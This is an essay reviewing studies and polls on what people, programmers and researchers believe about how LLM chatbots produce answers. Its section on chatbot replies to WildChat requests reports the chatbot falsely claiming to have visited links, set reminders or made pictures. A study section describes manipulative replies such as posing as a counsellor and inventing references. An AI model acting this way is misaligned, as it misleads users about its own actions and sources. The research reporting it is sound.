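Most people who use a chatbot never have to explain how it works, so researchers have to prompt them to express their beliefs. Some researchers ask people to draw the path a message takes. Others have them think aloud while doing a task, show them pairs of replies and ask about the difference, or hold group discussions about chatbots. Researchers can use these methods to learn what a folk theory contains and how its parts fit together, but they need a survey to find out how common it is.

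### Magic, a super searcher and a stochastic parrot

For the early study *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that could search the web. Nearly all were regular users. Each prepared at least three past conversations to discuss, then drew a diagram of how they thought the system turned their input into an answer, explaining it as they drew.

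Four participants treated the process as magic. In their drawings, a message goes to a model or a database and an answer comes back, with little in between. Eight described a "super searcher", a version of the lookup theory with a summarising step added. It picks out keywords, looks them up on the web or in a database taken from the web, and combines the results. One of the eight imagined rules that matched keywords to databases, and another assumed people helped produce the replies.

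The other six whose theories the researchers classified described a single trained model that generates each word in turn, partly at random, from the input and the words so far. The paper calls this a stochastic parrot. The label is unfortunate because the six had the process roughly right, and their account does not imply that a model can only string familiar phrases together, so they did not necessarily hold the autocomplete theory.

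All six had a technical background, but the paper's list of participants shows that three of the people who held the other theories did too.

| What participants believed | Technical background (9) | No technical background (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers come from magic | 2 | 2 |
| Answers come from a super searcher | 1 | 7 |
| Answers come from a stochastic parrot | 6 | 0 |
| Not classified | 0 | 1 |
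| The company uses messages to judge quality | 4 | 4 |
| The company uses messages as training data | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |

The sample is tiny, but the split on the parrot theory is unlikely to be luck. If background made no difference, the chance that all six people who held the theory would be among the nine technical participants, out of the 18 classified, is 1 in 221. A bigger worry is that the technical participants may know more about LLMs than the average programmer does, because the researchers recruited partly through their own social networks.

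Heavy use did not seem to teach people how the system worked. All four participants who described it as magic used ChatGPT every day and had access to GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, and one also used Claude, Bard and Bing Chat. They had functional models of how to use the system but lacked structural models of how it worked.

The super searcher theory was also less wrong for one of the eight people who held it, the Bing Chat user, because Bing Chat did search the web. The other seven used only the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which did not search the web.

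### What happens to a user's messages

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how the company used their conversations to improve the system, and a technical background made no visible difference to the answers. Eight people thought the company used their messages to judge the quality of answers, so that the system would learn to give more answers like the ones people had liked. Ten thought their messages became training data. Half of each group had a technical background. One participant described word-by-word generation correctly but still thought of messages only as a quality signal. This is not so surprising, since what a company does with its logs depends on its policies, which nobody can work out from knowing how a model picks the next word.

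The quality-signal theory is partly right, because developers do train models on human ratings. Its holders wrongly assumed that the content of a rated conversation stays out of the model. One woman could not see how the zip code in her prompt could affect a later answer. But a model may memorise details from the conversations used in this training and repeat them to someone else.

Among the ten who expected their messages to become training data, eight thought the messages would train a model shared by all users, and two thought they would train a personal one. One of the two had noticed that answers got much better during a conversation, a real improvement that came from the growing context rather than from training. The other was reluctant to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled the training. Products that keep notes about each user now give people better reason to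 believe they have a personal model.

Only three of the 19 interviewees mentioned the risk of memorisation before the interviewer did. One of them, who had a technical background, had seen it happen when he typed a classmate's name into his code editor and GitHub Copilot, an LLM-based coding assistant, completed it with the classmate's school ID. When the interviewers explained the risk to the other 16, four were surprised and became more worried, but most did not. Some said they had never shared anything sensitive, and others found the danger too abstract to picture.

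Technical participants knew more about controlling how their data was used. Four of the nine already knew that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats, compared with one of the ten others. But another technical participant thought Copilot was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline", when it actually sent data to a model in the cloud. A programmer who believes this might keep confidential code out of a chatbot but open it in an editor that sends it to a similar model.

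People's beliefs about where their data goes also vary with the product. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States around the time Google renamed Bard as Gemini. They asked participants to start booking a hotel through ChatGPT and through Gemini, then draw where their information went. ChatGPT searched for hotels through a plugin from the travel company Expedia. All 21 participants thought ChatGPT passed their details straight to Expedia, and none included OpenAI, ChatGPT's owner, in the path.

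For Gemini, nine of the 21 participants drew the equivalent route, straight to Google Hotels. Of the other 12, four thought Gemini handled the booking and exchanged data with Google along the way, four thought Gemini was only an interface and Google did the work, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. So 12 participants explained two similar products differently within one interview. Even the five participants who worked in IT or software gave three of the four explanations for Gemini between them.

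These beliefs went along with different levels of concern. Twenty people had privacy concerns about Gemini but only five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Expedia logo gave people something familiar to reason from, whereas most overlooked the Google Hotels logo or took it for part of Google. Their confidence in ChatGPT was not well founded, since OpenAI receives whatever a user types into it before anyone else does.

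### A search engine that people talk to

People also apply the lookup theory to newer products, where it is closer to the truth. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, which is separate from the coding assistant. The students knew other chatbots but not this one. They talked aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. They most often described Copilot as running a web search and summarising the results. This is nearly right, because Copilot gave its model, GPT-4, the results of a Bing search.

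Participants were much less sure how the chatbot chose what to include. Almost everyone said "popularity", but some meant the top search results, and others meant the pages with the most clicks, the claims that appeared in most sources, or the answers earlier users had liked.

The students also brought habits from web search. They sensibly looked out for paid placement, but they tended to treat a citation as proof and leave it unopened. One student who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened a link, assuming from the address that it was legitimate. It led to a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "sage and thyme" as a mnemonic. The student was confused but still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, and only then began to wonder. Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine explains where the pages come from, but it overlooks the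 model, which can attach the wrong page to a claim. When students planned to check something, many said they would use Google, where they might well find the same pages again.

Many of them combined this with a version of the program theory. They expected a reworded question to get a different answer, but the same question to get the same answer unless the underlying sources changed. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own prompt. Some gave as much detail as they could because they thought it would get them a more detailed answer, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot would miss things in long ones. They had picked up these rules by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and none mentioned guidance from the company.

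Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they build folk theories in three ways: interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Someone who takes "machine learning" at face value may wrongly conclude that the chatbot is learning from them as they type. In Seymour and colleagues' interviews, students distinguished "AI" from "algorithms". To them, Copilot was AI, but TikTok had an algorithm that could identify what they liked without being told. Apart from the few who knew some machine learning, they had only vague ideas of where else AI might be used.

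Li and colleagues also found that the groups' theories covered what chatbots are like and what people expected from them, as well as where chatbots get their knowledge.

### Explaining nonsense and manipulation

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them replies that made no sense, then interviewed them. People with a computer-science background took these replies for errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. The chatbot had seemed polite and soothing, but some came to see it as an obscure alien and others as a humanlike being that might be hostile to humanity.

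This is the clearest contrast between technical and lay users after the one in Zhang and colleagues' interviews, but it does not show that technical knowledge causes the difference. People without a computer-science background who had used LLMs consistently also called the nonsense an error, perhaps because they had seen it before. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpret the result this way in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, arguing that people are unsettled when they have no theory that can account for an odd reply.

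People divide differently over manipulative replies, because a company might want its chatbot to give them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 people aged 18 to 29 read 11 pairs of replies, each with one neutral reply and one that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or unrequested product links. Participants said whether either reply felt manipulative and, if so, who was responsible.

Their answers depended on the tactic. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. Everyone judged all 11 pairs, so many must have switched between explanations, treating one reply as a business decision and another as something the model did by itself.

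Thirteen of the 34 participants studied or worked in computer science, data science, machine learning or information systems, but the paper does not break down the blame by background. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had no clear link with whether they spotted the manipulation. One computer-science student used the standard technical term for the invented references, "hallucinating", but also attributed a motive to the model, saying it was "making things up to look authoritative".

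For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Who respondents held responsible for these answers varied with their level of education and with how often they thought they had received such answers. Education is a poor measure of technical knowledge, though, so this finding is weak evidence about developers.

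### Holding several theories at once

In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, one Bing Chat user described the chatbot as a search system with people behind it. He had told it about his late brother and said of the conversation, "He wanted to know everything." Another participant, who had a technical background, explained that ChatGPT produces answers word by word, and was also among those who treated it as a friend or therapist.

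Neither man was necessarily contradicting himself. In Shanahan's account of the intentional stance, people can talk about a machine as if it had wishes without believing that it does. People may also use different theories for different purposes, such as the search theory to tell an interviewer where answers come from and the mind theory to decide what to type next. Some of the students using Copilot thought it best to address it as they would a person, although the most common theory in that group was that it was a search engine.

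Rapp and colleagues' participants switched theories for another reason, because the chatbot did something their first theory could not explain. A single interview about a system that is working well would miss this kind of change, such as the shift from seeing the chatbot as a polite assistant to seeing it as an alien.

### Theories made up on request

Some participants may have formed these theories only when a researcher asked for them. One participant whose drawing Zhang and colleagues classified as "magic" said while explaining it, "I never thought about that before." Wang and colleagues report that most of their participants did not understand how the systems worked and looked for cues when asked, which is why a logo influenced their explanations so much. Stated beliefs can also change with what a person has just seen. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental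 Capacities People Attribute*, a short video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs.

The questions also influence which theories researchers find. Zhang and colleagues asked about producing answers and about improving the system, and found theories of both. Wang and colleagues asked about the flow of data and found theories about companies. Seymour and colleagues took some of their questions from research on web search, including one about why Copilot had chosen the websites it linked to. They also introduced Copilot by having it look up the day's weather. Both steps could have nudged students towards the search theory. Because that theory was close to the truth for Copilot, we can't tell from the interviews what the students already believed and what the session suggested.

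People describe chatbots differently when no interviewer is present. *Discursively negotiating AI* applied text mining to posts in online communities and found that users portrayed chatbots as a "creative partner" and a "technology of power", among other things. These portrayals describe a chatbot's role and influence but don't explain how it produces an answer. The study may have missed talk about mechanism because it focused on social meanings, or most users may seldom think about mechanism unless something goes wrong.

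Each interview study had between 12 and 34 participants, many of them students or people who already used chatbots regularly, and "technical background" could mean anything from a computing degree to a job in IT. None was designed to study people who build products on LLMs, and interviews with working developers are mostly about code.

A theory that someone makes up on the spot can still affect what they do, since users have to improvise in much the same way when they get a baffling reply. But a reported belief is more convincing when the person already acts on it. The man who had seen Copilot produce his classmate's ID described memorisation to the interviewer, and he also took precautions against it. When he wanted ChatGPT to proofread an unpublished paper, he pasted in only one or a few sentences at a time so that it could never memorise the whole paper.

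## Surveys of how common each belief is

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. Of those polled, 45% thought the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, which is the plainest form of the lookup theory. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, as many older, rule-based chatbots did. Together these groups make up 66%, so at most about a third of those polled gave the right answer.

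### Where people think answers come from

*What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023), an earlier Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 US adults, included a similar question but had different results. In May 2023, 32% of respondents recognised that LLMs such as ChatGPT create responses from word patterns and relationships learned from internet text. Only 15% chose a wrong answer, and 53% said they were not sure.

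Wrong answers more than quadrupled between the two polls, but misunderstanding probably didn't spread that fast. At most 34% of Searchlight's respondents could have said they were unsure, so many more people chose an explanation than in Pew's survey. Some may have grown more confident as chatbots became familiar, and others may have picked whichever option sounded closest. If everyone who was unsure in 2023 had chosen a wrong answer, 68% would have been wrong, which is about what Searchlight found. Someone like the interviewee who had never thought about the matter until Zhang and colleagues asked might have ticked "database" in a multiple-choice poll and been counted as a believer in the lookup theory.

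Correct answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who holds the autocomplete theory would choose Pew's correct option, since it mentions word patterns and leaves open whether they explain everything an LLM does. Someone who noticed only the phrase about text from the internet, and took it to mean a search, might choose it too. The 32% who answered correctly therefore include people with quite different theories.

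Pew's sample is the better guide to the whole population, because Pew recruits most of its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. In 2023, knowledge varied widely by education and age. Among college graduates, 49% answered correctly, compared with 17% of people with a high school education or less. About half of the graduates either chose a wrong answer or did not know. By age, the figures were 45% correct for adults under 30 and 15% for those aged 65 and over.

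The lookup theory is also harder to test now than in 2023, because many chatbots do search the web. Seymour and colleagues' students used Copilot and described it as searching the web. If they had taken the Searchlight poll, they might have chosen "looks up an exact answer in a database" as the closest option and been counted as mistaken.

Experts who correct the public can run into the same problem. In a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), 37% of US adults said they used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. A computer scientist who commented on the results found this worrying and described ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as text generators, not search engines. That is true of the models inside them, but all three products can search, so a person who took the correction literally would be wrong about where today's news in an answer came from. It would be more informative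 to ask whether the product can fetch pages and whether it copies its answer from them or writes a new one. The students using Copilot would probably have answered both questions correctly.

### Confidence and tested knowledge

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, has surveyed around 5,000 US adults three times since 2024. Its researchers ask people whether they understand AI and also test them. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* describes the first test, from October and November 2024. Respondents labelled eight statements about AI, three of which were true, as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "not sure". Of the respondents, 27% got two or fewer right, 51% got three or four, and 23% got five or more. Someone choosing labels at random would average 2.7 right, so the middle group did not do much better than chance.

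The third wave, in July 2026, tested 5,154 respondents on 12 statements. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The average score on the test was 48%. Because the number of statements changed, nobody can tell from these scores whether knowledge rose along with confidence.

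Daily users, who made up 27% of the sample, were much more confident in their understanding than other respondents but scored only slightly higher on the test. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. The published figures imply that the corresponding numbers for everyone else were about 50% and just under 48%.

Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The figures are consistent with this, but they compare different people at a single point in time, and confident people may be more likely to start using AI. Either way, the result is consistent with the interviews in which four daily ChatGPT users described it as magic.

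YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for and found a similarly small gap. Overall, 34% knew, compared with 41% of daily users. This is a weak test of understanding, since a person can have a good idea of how the model works without having met the term, and someone who knows the term can still believe that the model looks up answers in a database.

Other polls test what people think AI can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scored 2,000 US adults on their beliefs about 16 AI capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the poll. Only 24% of respondents got 12 or more right. People's ratings of their own understanding often didn't match their scores, and 45% of the high scorers claimed no more than a basic understanding. Respondents who considered themselves experts, or who worked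 in tech, tended to have views on regulation closer to those of the low scorers.

Questions about capability can mislead because a respondent with a wrong theory can still answer correctly. Just under half of Bryson Gillette's respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. A person who thinks chatbots have humanlike motives would find this question easy, while someone who knows that a model predicts tokens might wrongly conclude that a text predictor can't deceive anybody.

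Second, the answer key may be disputed or go out of date. Bryson Gillette counted it as a fact that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, which is a reasonable position, but a quiz can't settle it. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports on an older quiz in which 79% of respondents said that AI can write basic software programs by itself, an answer that was scored as wrong. Anyone who has used a coding agent would now score it as right.

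### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

A low score on a test of this kind may predict what a person does, even though it does not identify which wrong theory they hold. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. Four initial surveys showed that people expect the opposite, but data from several countries and six further studies contradicted that expectation. Literacy here means objective knowledge, and receptivity, according to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, means an interest in having AI complete tasks.

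Tully and colleagues found that a sense of magic accounted for the link between lower AI literacy and greater interest in using AI. People with lower literacy were more likely to feel awe when AI did something that seems to need a human quality, and the link depended on the task being of that kind. Differences in beliefs about AI's capability, its ethics and its effect on humanity did not account for the link. This gives some weight to the "magic" drawings by four people in Zhang and colleagues' interviews, because having no theory of how a system works can itself affect whether someone wants to use it.

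The Monitor's first wave seems to contradict this, because people with more education and income knew more about AI and were also more likely to use it and trust it. But people use AI partly because their jobs require it, so higher use doesn't necessarily mean greater willingness. In the Monitor's second wave, in the summer of 2025, Rutgers researchers found that more than a quarter of employed adults in New Jersey had jobs that required AI tools, rising to 44% among those with graduate degrees. An educated person may use a chatbot every day without feeling any awe. Job requirements don't explain the higher trust as easily, and the two projects measured knowledge with different questions, so the disagreement about trust remains.

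Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from aiming products at people with lower AI literacy, and that demystifying AI could make it less appealing. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of the research for marketing classes, adds that emphasizing magic may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

### What researchers say about intelligence and understanding

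None of these polls shows how software developers as a group would explain where an LLM's answer comes from, so none gives a figure for developers comparable to Searchlight's 45%. Surveys of technical people have mostly reached researchers, and have asked about intelligence, creativity and consciousness instead. They are useful evidence on the mind theory and, to some extent, on the reasoning theory.

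*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 303 researchers completed between November 2024 and January 2025. Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, and most were academics in north-western Europe or North America. About 71% disagreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and about 60% disagreed that future systems built on similar technology will be.

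Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86% disagreeing. Højer and colleagues also single out researchers who gave their field as "AI", but 73% of them disagreed, which is barely above the average for the whole sample. Seniority made a bigger difference. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed, whereas 56% of students agreed. The survey can't show whether this was because students had used the systems more, had different ideas of intelligence or were less attached to older views of the field.

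Researchers may reject the word "intelligent" for reasons that have little to do with how the model works, so the follow-up questions are more informative. Respondents chose which criteria mattered for intelligence and which current systems lacked. Reasoning, defined as logical inference, mattered to 83%, and 59% said that current systems lacked it. Only 32% said the systems lacked problem solving, defined as solving specific problems in a familiar domain. A fair number of researchers therefore seem to have believed that LLMs solve problems without reasoning their way to the answer, which is close to the opposite of the reasoning theory. The survey came before most of the AI proofs of long-open mathematical statements, and some respondents would surely answer differently today.

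About a third of respondents said that current systems lacked understanding. Højer and colleagues see this as a change since the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, which received 327 valid responses from researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Those researchers split evenly on whether a generative model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

Opinion may well have changed, but this comparison can't establish that it did. In 2022, respondents who accepted that models could understand language had to say so, whereas in the later survey they only had to leave a box unticked. An unticked box is weak evidence of belief. For example, 47% of the researchers did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, as something LLM-based systems lack. It is hard to believe that nearly half of them thought ChatGPT was embodied.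 More likely, they left boxes unticked for things they considered irrelevant. The comparison is also difficult because respondents had to define "understand" for themselves in the later survey, and the phrase "some non-trivial sense" left its meaning almost as open in the earlier one.

Højer and colleagues also asked researchers which living things and machines on a list were intelligent. More researchers chose ants than current LLM-based systems, and more chose those systems than amoebas. Slightly fewer chose agents than LLM-based systems without agency, which is odd if intelligence means adapting to new situations and acting on them.

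Only 16.2% of the researchers had creating intelligent technology as a goal, and this group was more likely to call existing systems intelligent. Perhaps people who believe in machine intelligence choose to work on it, or perhaps working on it makes them more willing to call systems intelligent. This difference is a reason not to treat "AI experts" as one population, especially as the sample had only 59 respondents from industry and probably few from the companies that build the largest models.

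### Creativity, thought and consciousness

Experts sometimes hold a strong form of the mind theory. In 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and most of the field dismissed the claim. Loakman and Lin (2026) compared practitioners with the public on questions like this in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. In 2025 they surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who worked on AI and 212 other people, most of them European, using a scale from 1 (a firm no) to 5 (a firm yes).

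| Question | Practitioners' average | Public's average | Chance that a practitioner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are AI systems capable of being creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 | 73% |
| Is AI capable of generating art? | 2.49 | 1.61 | 66% |
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 | 65% |
| Will an AI system ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 | 62% |

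The last column, calculated from the paper's test statistics, gives the probability that a randomly chosen practitioner gave a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the public. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no difference.

Both groups leaned towards no on every question, but the public did so much more firmly. The public's average of 1.44 on thinking and consciousness means that at least 56% chose the lowest score. On creativity, 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea, compared with 32% of practitioners. The practitioners' higher averages suggest that the mind theory is not mainly a lay mistake that technical knowledge corrects.

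Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define creativity as producing unique ideas, which a model can do by recombining what it learned. If so, the two groups could agree about what an LLM does and disagree only about whether to call it creative. A difference in definitions would not explain the gap on consciousness as easily.

The question about consciousness is hard to interpret because it also asks about thinking. A practitioner who believes that LLMs think but feel nothing has no accurate way to answer and might choose 2 or 3, which would raise the practitioners' average even if none of them believed in machine consciousness. Wording matters a good deal. In the older quiz that *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes, people split almost evenly between "true", "false" and "don't know" on whether AI can think for itself, but many of Bryson Gillette's respondents readily recognised that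 AI can't experience genuine emotions. A single percentage for "people who think AI has a mind" would hide the difference between these questions.

The public respondents in this survey were also unusually negative about AI. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap survey responses. Of this group, 83% thought AI was currently bad for society, and only 10% expected its long-term effect to be good, compared with 17% of US adults in a Pew survey. People who dislike AI may be reluctant to credit it with creativity or thought. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect feelings about the industry, and a survey of a more typical public might find a smaller gap.

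Practitioners also disagreed among themselves. Asked whether AI will ever need protections like human rights, 42% strongly said no, 17% said no but less strongly, and 21% were neutral. The remaining 20% or so thought it would, which is a sizable minority even in a sample of 76.

The closest group to ordinary developers in this survey is the 30% of its public group, about 64 people, who worked in technology outside AI. Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between them and the rest of the public, so there is no sign here that working in tech brings someone's views on machine creativity or consciousness closer to those of people who work on AI. But with groups this small, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference, and "technology" includes people who sell software as well as people who write it.

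## What programmers' chat logs reveal about their expectations

Chat logs record what programmers typed when they wanted something done, rather than what they say about AI in a survey. A programmer who pastes a link into a chatbot and asks for the data behind it seems to expect the chatbot to open links. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched Python conversations for mistaken expectations of this kind. They greatly expanded the study in 2026.

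O'Brien and colleagues' list of candidate misconceptions began at a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled the confusions they had noticed among programmers. O'Brien and colleagues added more from published studies and their own experience. Some were about LLMs in general, such as the belief that a model's explanation of its code describes how it wrote the code. Others were about a particular product, such as the belief that it can search the web.

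The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Zhao's team gathered them by offering free use of OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to anyone who agreed to let the team publish the transcripts. Two members of O'Brien's team each read 250 randomly chosen Python conversations. After discussion, at least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception in 50 of the 500.

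| What the user seemed to expect | Typical request | Conversations (of 500) | Kept for the larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | Use the data at this link | 20 | Yes |
| Finding errors that only appear when a program runs | Remove all errors from this program | 14 | No |
| Calculation | Give the value of this expression | 7 | Yes |
| Running code | Run this and tell me the output | 4 | Yes |
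| Memory of past sessions | Add a feature to the code from our last chat | 4 | Yes |
| Output other than text | Draw a graph of a share price | 3 | Yes |
| Access to the user's computer | Run this in my terminal | 3 | Yes |
| Control over sources | Use only code from this repository | 2 | No |
| Up-to-date knowledge | Use the latest version of this library | 1 | Yes |
| A command to clear the chat | Clear the chat | 1 | Yes |
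| Other actions | Take a screenshot | 1 | No |

(Some conversations count in more than one row.)

Three other researchers then labelled 29 of these conversations and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The team therefore dropped the three categories that were hardest to infer from a prompt and wrote stricter rules for the other eight. For example, someone who asked for a plot and happily accepted Python code no longer counted.

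For the larger study, language models screened 11,429 conversations and the researchers checked the 754 most promising by hand. They found at least one of the eight expectations in 450, or about 4% of all those screened. In the first sample, the same expectations had appeared in up to 43 of the 500 conversations, or about 9%. Stricter rules probably explain much of the drop, but the screening also discarded about half of the possible cases before anyone read them. O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as minimums, not as estimates of how common each expectation was.

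Some of the labelled requests may not have been mistakes. One user linked to a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers and asked for a program to predict who survived. The researchers counted this request because of the link, though they expected the model to know the dataset from its training. They also counted requests for programs that extract information from a named website, because writing one requires knowing how the site's pages are laid out, but those users may only have wanted a first draft.

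### "Did you call the function?"

In one conversation from the first sample, a user pasted in a homework assignment with a Python program and instructions to click Run and see what was wrong. The chatbot explained why the program was "not running". The user then asked, "did you call the function to make it run?"

A teacher presumably wrote the instruction to click Run, so the follow-up question is better evidence of what the user expected. On the most natural reading, the user thought the chatbot had run the program and was reporting what happened, as a tutor might. This fits the mind theory, but it also fits the simpler belief that a chatbot, being software, can run other software. In fact, the chatbot predicted its explanation from the program's text alone.

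The user may instead have been suggesting a fix for the bug, since beginners often define a function and forget to call it. Another user was much less ambiguous. After asking for a plot and getting a script, this user told the chatbot to "directly draw a plot in this chat window."

Even a clear request doesn't show which of the five folk theories a programmer holds. Someone who expects web access may hold the lookup theory, or may understand token prediction and assume that this product has a search tool. The expectation still matters because a programmer who thinks the chatbot has just read a library's official documentation has more reason to trust its answers about that library.

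### What a model needs to debug, check or speed up a program

Other requests raised questions about what a model needs in order to do a job properly. O'Brien and colleagues describe these cases but do not count them in the larger study, because a programmer who understood the model correctly might have typed the same words.

Debugging was the most common case. Users asked the chatbot to fix every bug, to make a function "error proof", or to say whether a program would work. A model can find many errors by reading code, such as a missing bracket or a misspelt variable, but other errors depend on things outside the code, such as whether the user has installed a library. One user asked whether anything was wrong with code for training a model on their files of cryptocurrency prices. The chatbot could read the code but not the files, so it could not have noticed, for example, a column with an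 unexpected name. Many users did paste in error messages from running their programs, which suggests that they knew the chatbot could not produce these itself.

A model also needs information about a program's purpose to check whether the program is correct. One user pasted in code and asked what was missing, without saying what the code should do. O'Brien and colleagues wonder whether people who write such prompts imagine the model as something like the automatic graders in programming courses, which compare a student's work with a known standard.

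Requests for faster code are often reasonable. Advice to replace a slow Python loop with a specialised numerical library is common on the web, so a model can give it without measuring anything. But one user asked how long some code would take to run on a Ryzen 5 5600X processor, and a model that can't run the code can only guess.

Users also asked for the "full code" after a small change. Version-control software would leave every other line unchanged, but the model rewrites the whole program token by token and may alter something else. Other users pasted in very long prompts, including one with 6,122 words of code and earlier chat. That is roughly 8,000 tokens, well within the 128,000-token context window of the GPT-4 version involved, but a model may use a long context poorly. Earlier research on programming tools uses the term "monotonicity belief" for the assumption that more information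 always improves the result.

These logs contain almost no evidence of the program theory. O'Brien and colleagues expected some users to be surprised when the same prompt produced different answers, but few users repeated a prompt, so the logs can't show how many expected identical answers.

### How the chatbot replied

A refusal might have corrected some of these expectations, but the chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in only 138 of the 450 conversations, or 31%. In others, it added a caveat, such as the date when its training data ended, or substituted an easier task. Sometimes it falsely claimed to have visited links, set a reminder, or made a picture, and it even gave an address for the picture.

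A correct answer can also mislead users about what a chatbot can do. When asked for "75%" as an exponential, the chatbot wrote a Python program and gave 2.117 as its output. That is the right value of e^0.75, but the chatbot had not run the program. A user who checked the number would have found it correct and might have concluded that the chatbot could run code.

Explicit refusals were most common when users wanted output other than text (63%) and much rarer when they wanted web access (25%). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can easily write as if it had read a web page but can't fake a picture in a text window. This is plausible, but excluding users who accepted code in place of a plot exaggerated the gap, because it raised the share of remaining conversations in which the chatbot had refused.

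Requests for web access also recurred in separate conversations for 18% of the IP addresses that made them, while requests for non-text output never did. Perhaps users learned from the failures they could see. Or perhaps users who were refused took the task elsewhere and stopped appearing in the log, while those who got a convincing made-up answer came back.

### Mistake, trial or habit

A person may ask a chatbot for something it can't do because they believe it can, because they want to find out, or out of habit. Some WildChat users typed trivial sums, possibly to test the chatbot, and others asked it whether it could run code. Testing an unfamiliar product is a sensible way to learn about it, especially when a failed attempt does no harm.

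*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) offers some indirect evidence for habit. It followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that individuals barely changed how they used it over six months. Their messages became only 6–10% more complex, for example. The study measured features such as sentence length and type of task, not beliefs. But if people's habits are this stable, someone who learned to paste links into a chatbot that could search may well keep doing so with one that can't.

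Researchers also can't learn much from the logs about who these people were. WildChat users had no accounts, so researchers can only link conversations by hashed IP addresses, which people may share or change. Zhao and colleagues thought most users probably worked in or around IT, because of the site where the team hosted the chatbot. But anyone can ask for Python code, including a student with no interest in programming. O'Brien and colleagues could not separate professional developers from beginners, so their results apply to people doing programming tasks, not to technical users as a group.

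Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat over-represents experienced, heavy users. They also found many requests that looked automated, but the worst of these came after the period O'Brien and colleagues studied. It is hard to say how the bias toward heavy users would skew the results, because these users may know more about what a chatbot can do, or they may test its limits more often.

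### The same request to a different product

To call an expectation mistaken, we need to know what the product could do at the time. WildChat is useful for this because its configuration is public. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site sent users' messages to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and returned text replies. It had no web search, file uploads, image tools or code interpreter, and nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

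Some of these features already existed elsewhere. In July 2023, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT subscribers switch on a Python interpreter for GPT-4, and later made it a default feature. The result of asking a chatbot to run a short, self-contained program and report its output would therefore have depended on which product the user had.

| Product and date | Could it run the program? |
|---|---|
| WildChat with GPT-4, late 2023 | No |
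| ChatGPT with GPT-4, July 2023, interpreter switched off | No |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, July 2023, interpreter switched on | Yes |
| An assistant in the code editor Cursor, 2026 | Yes, in the developer's own project |

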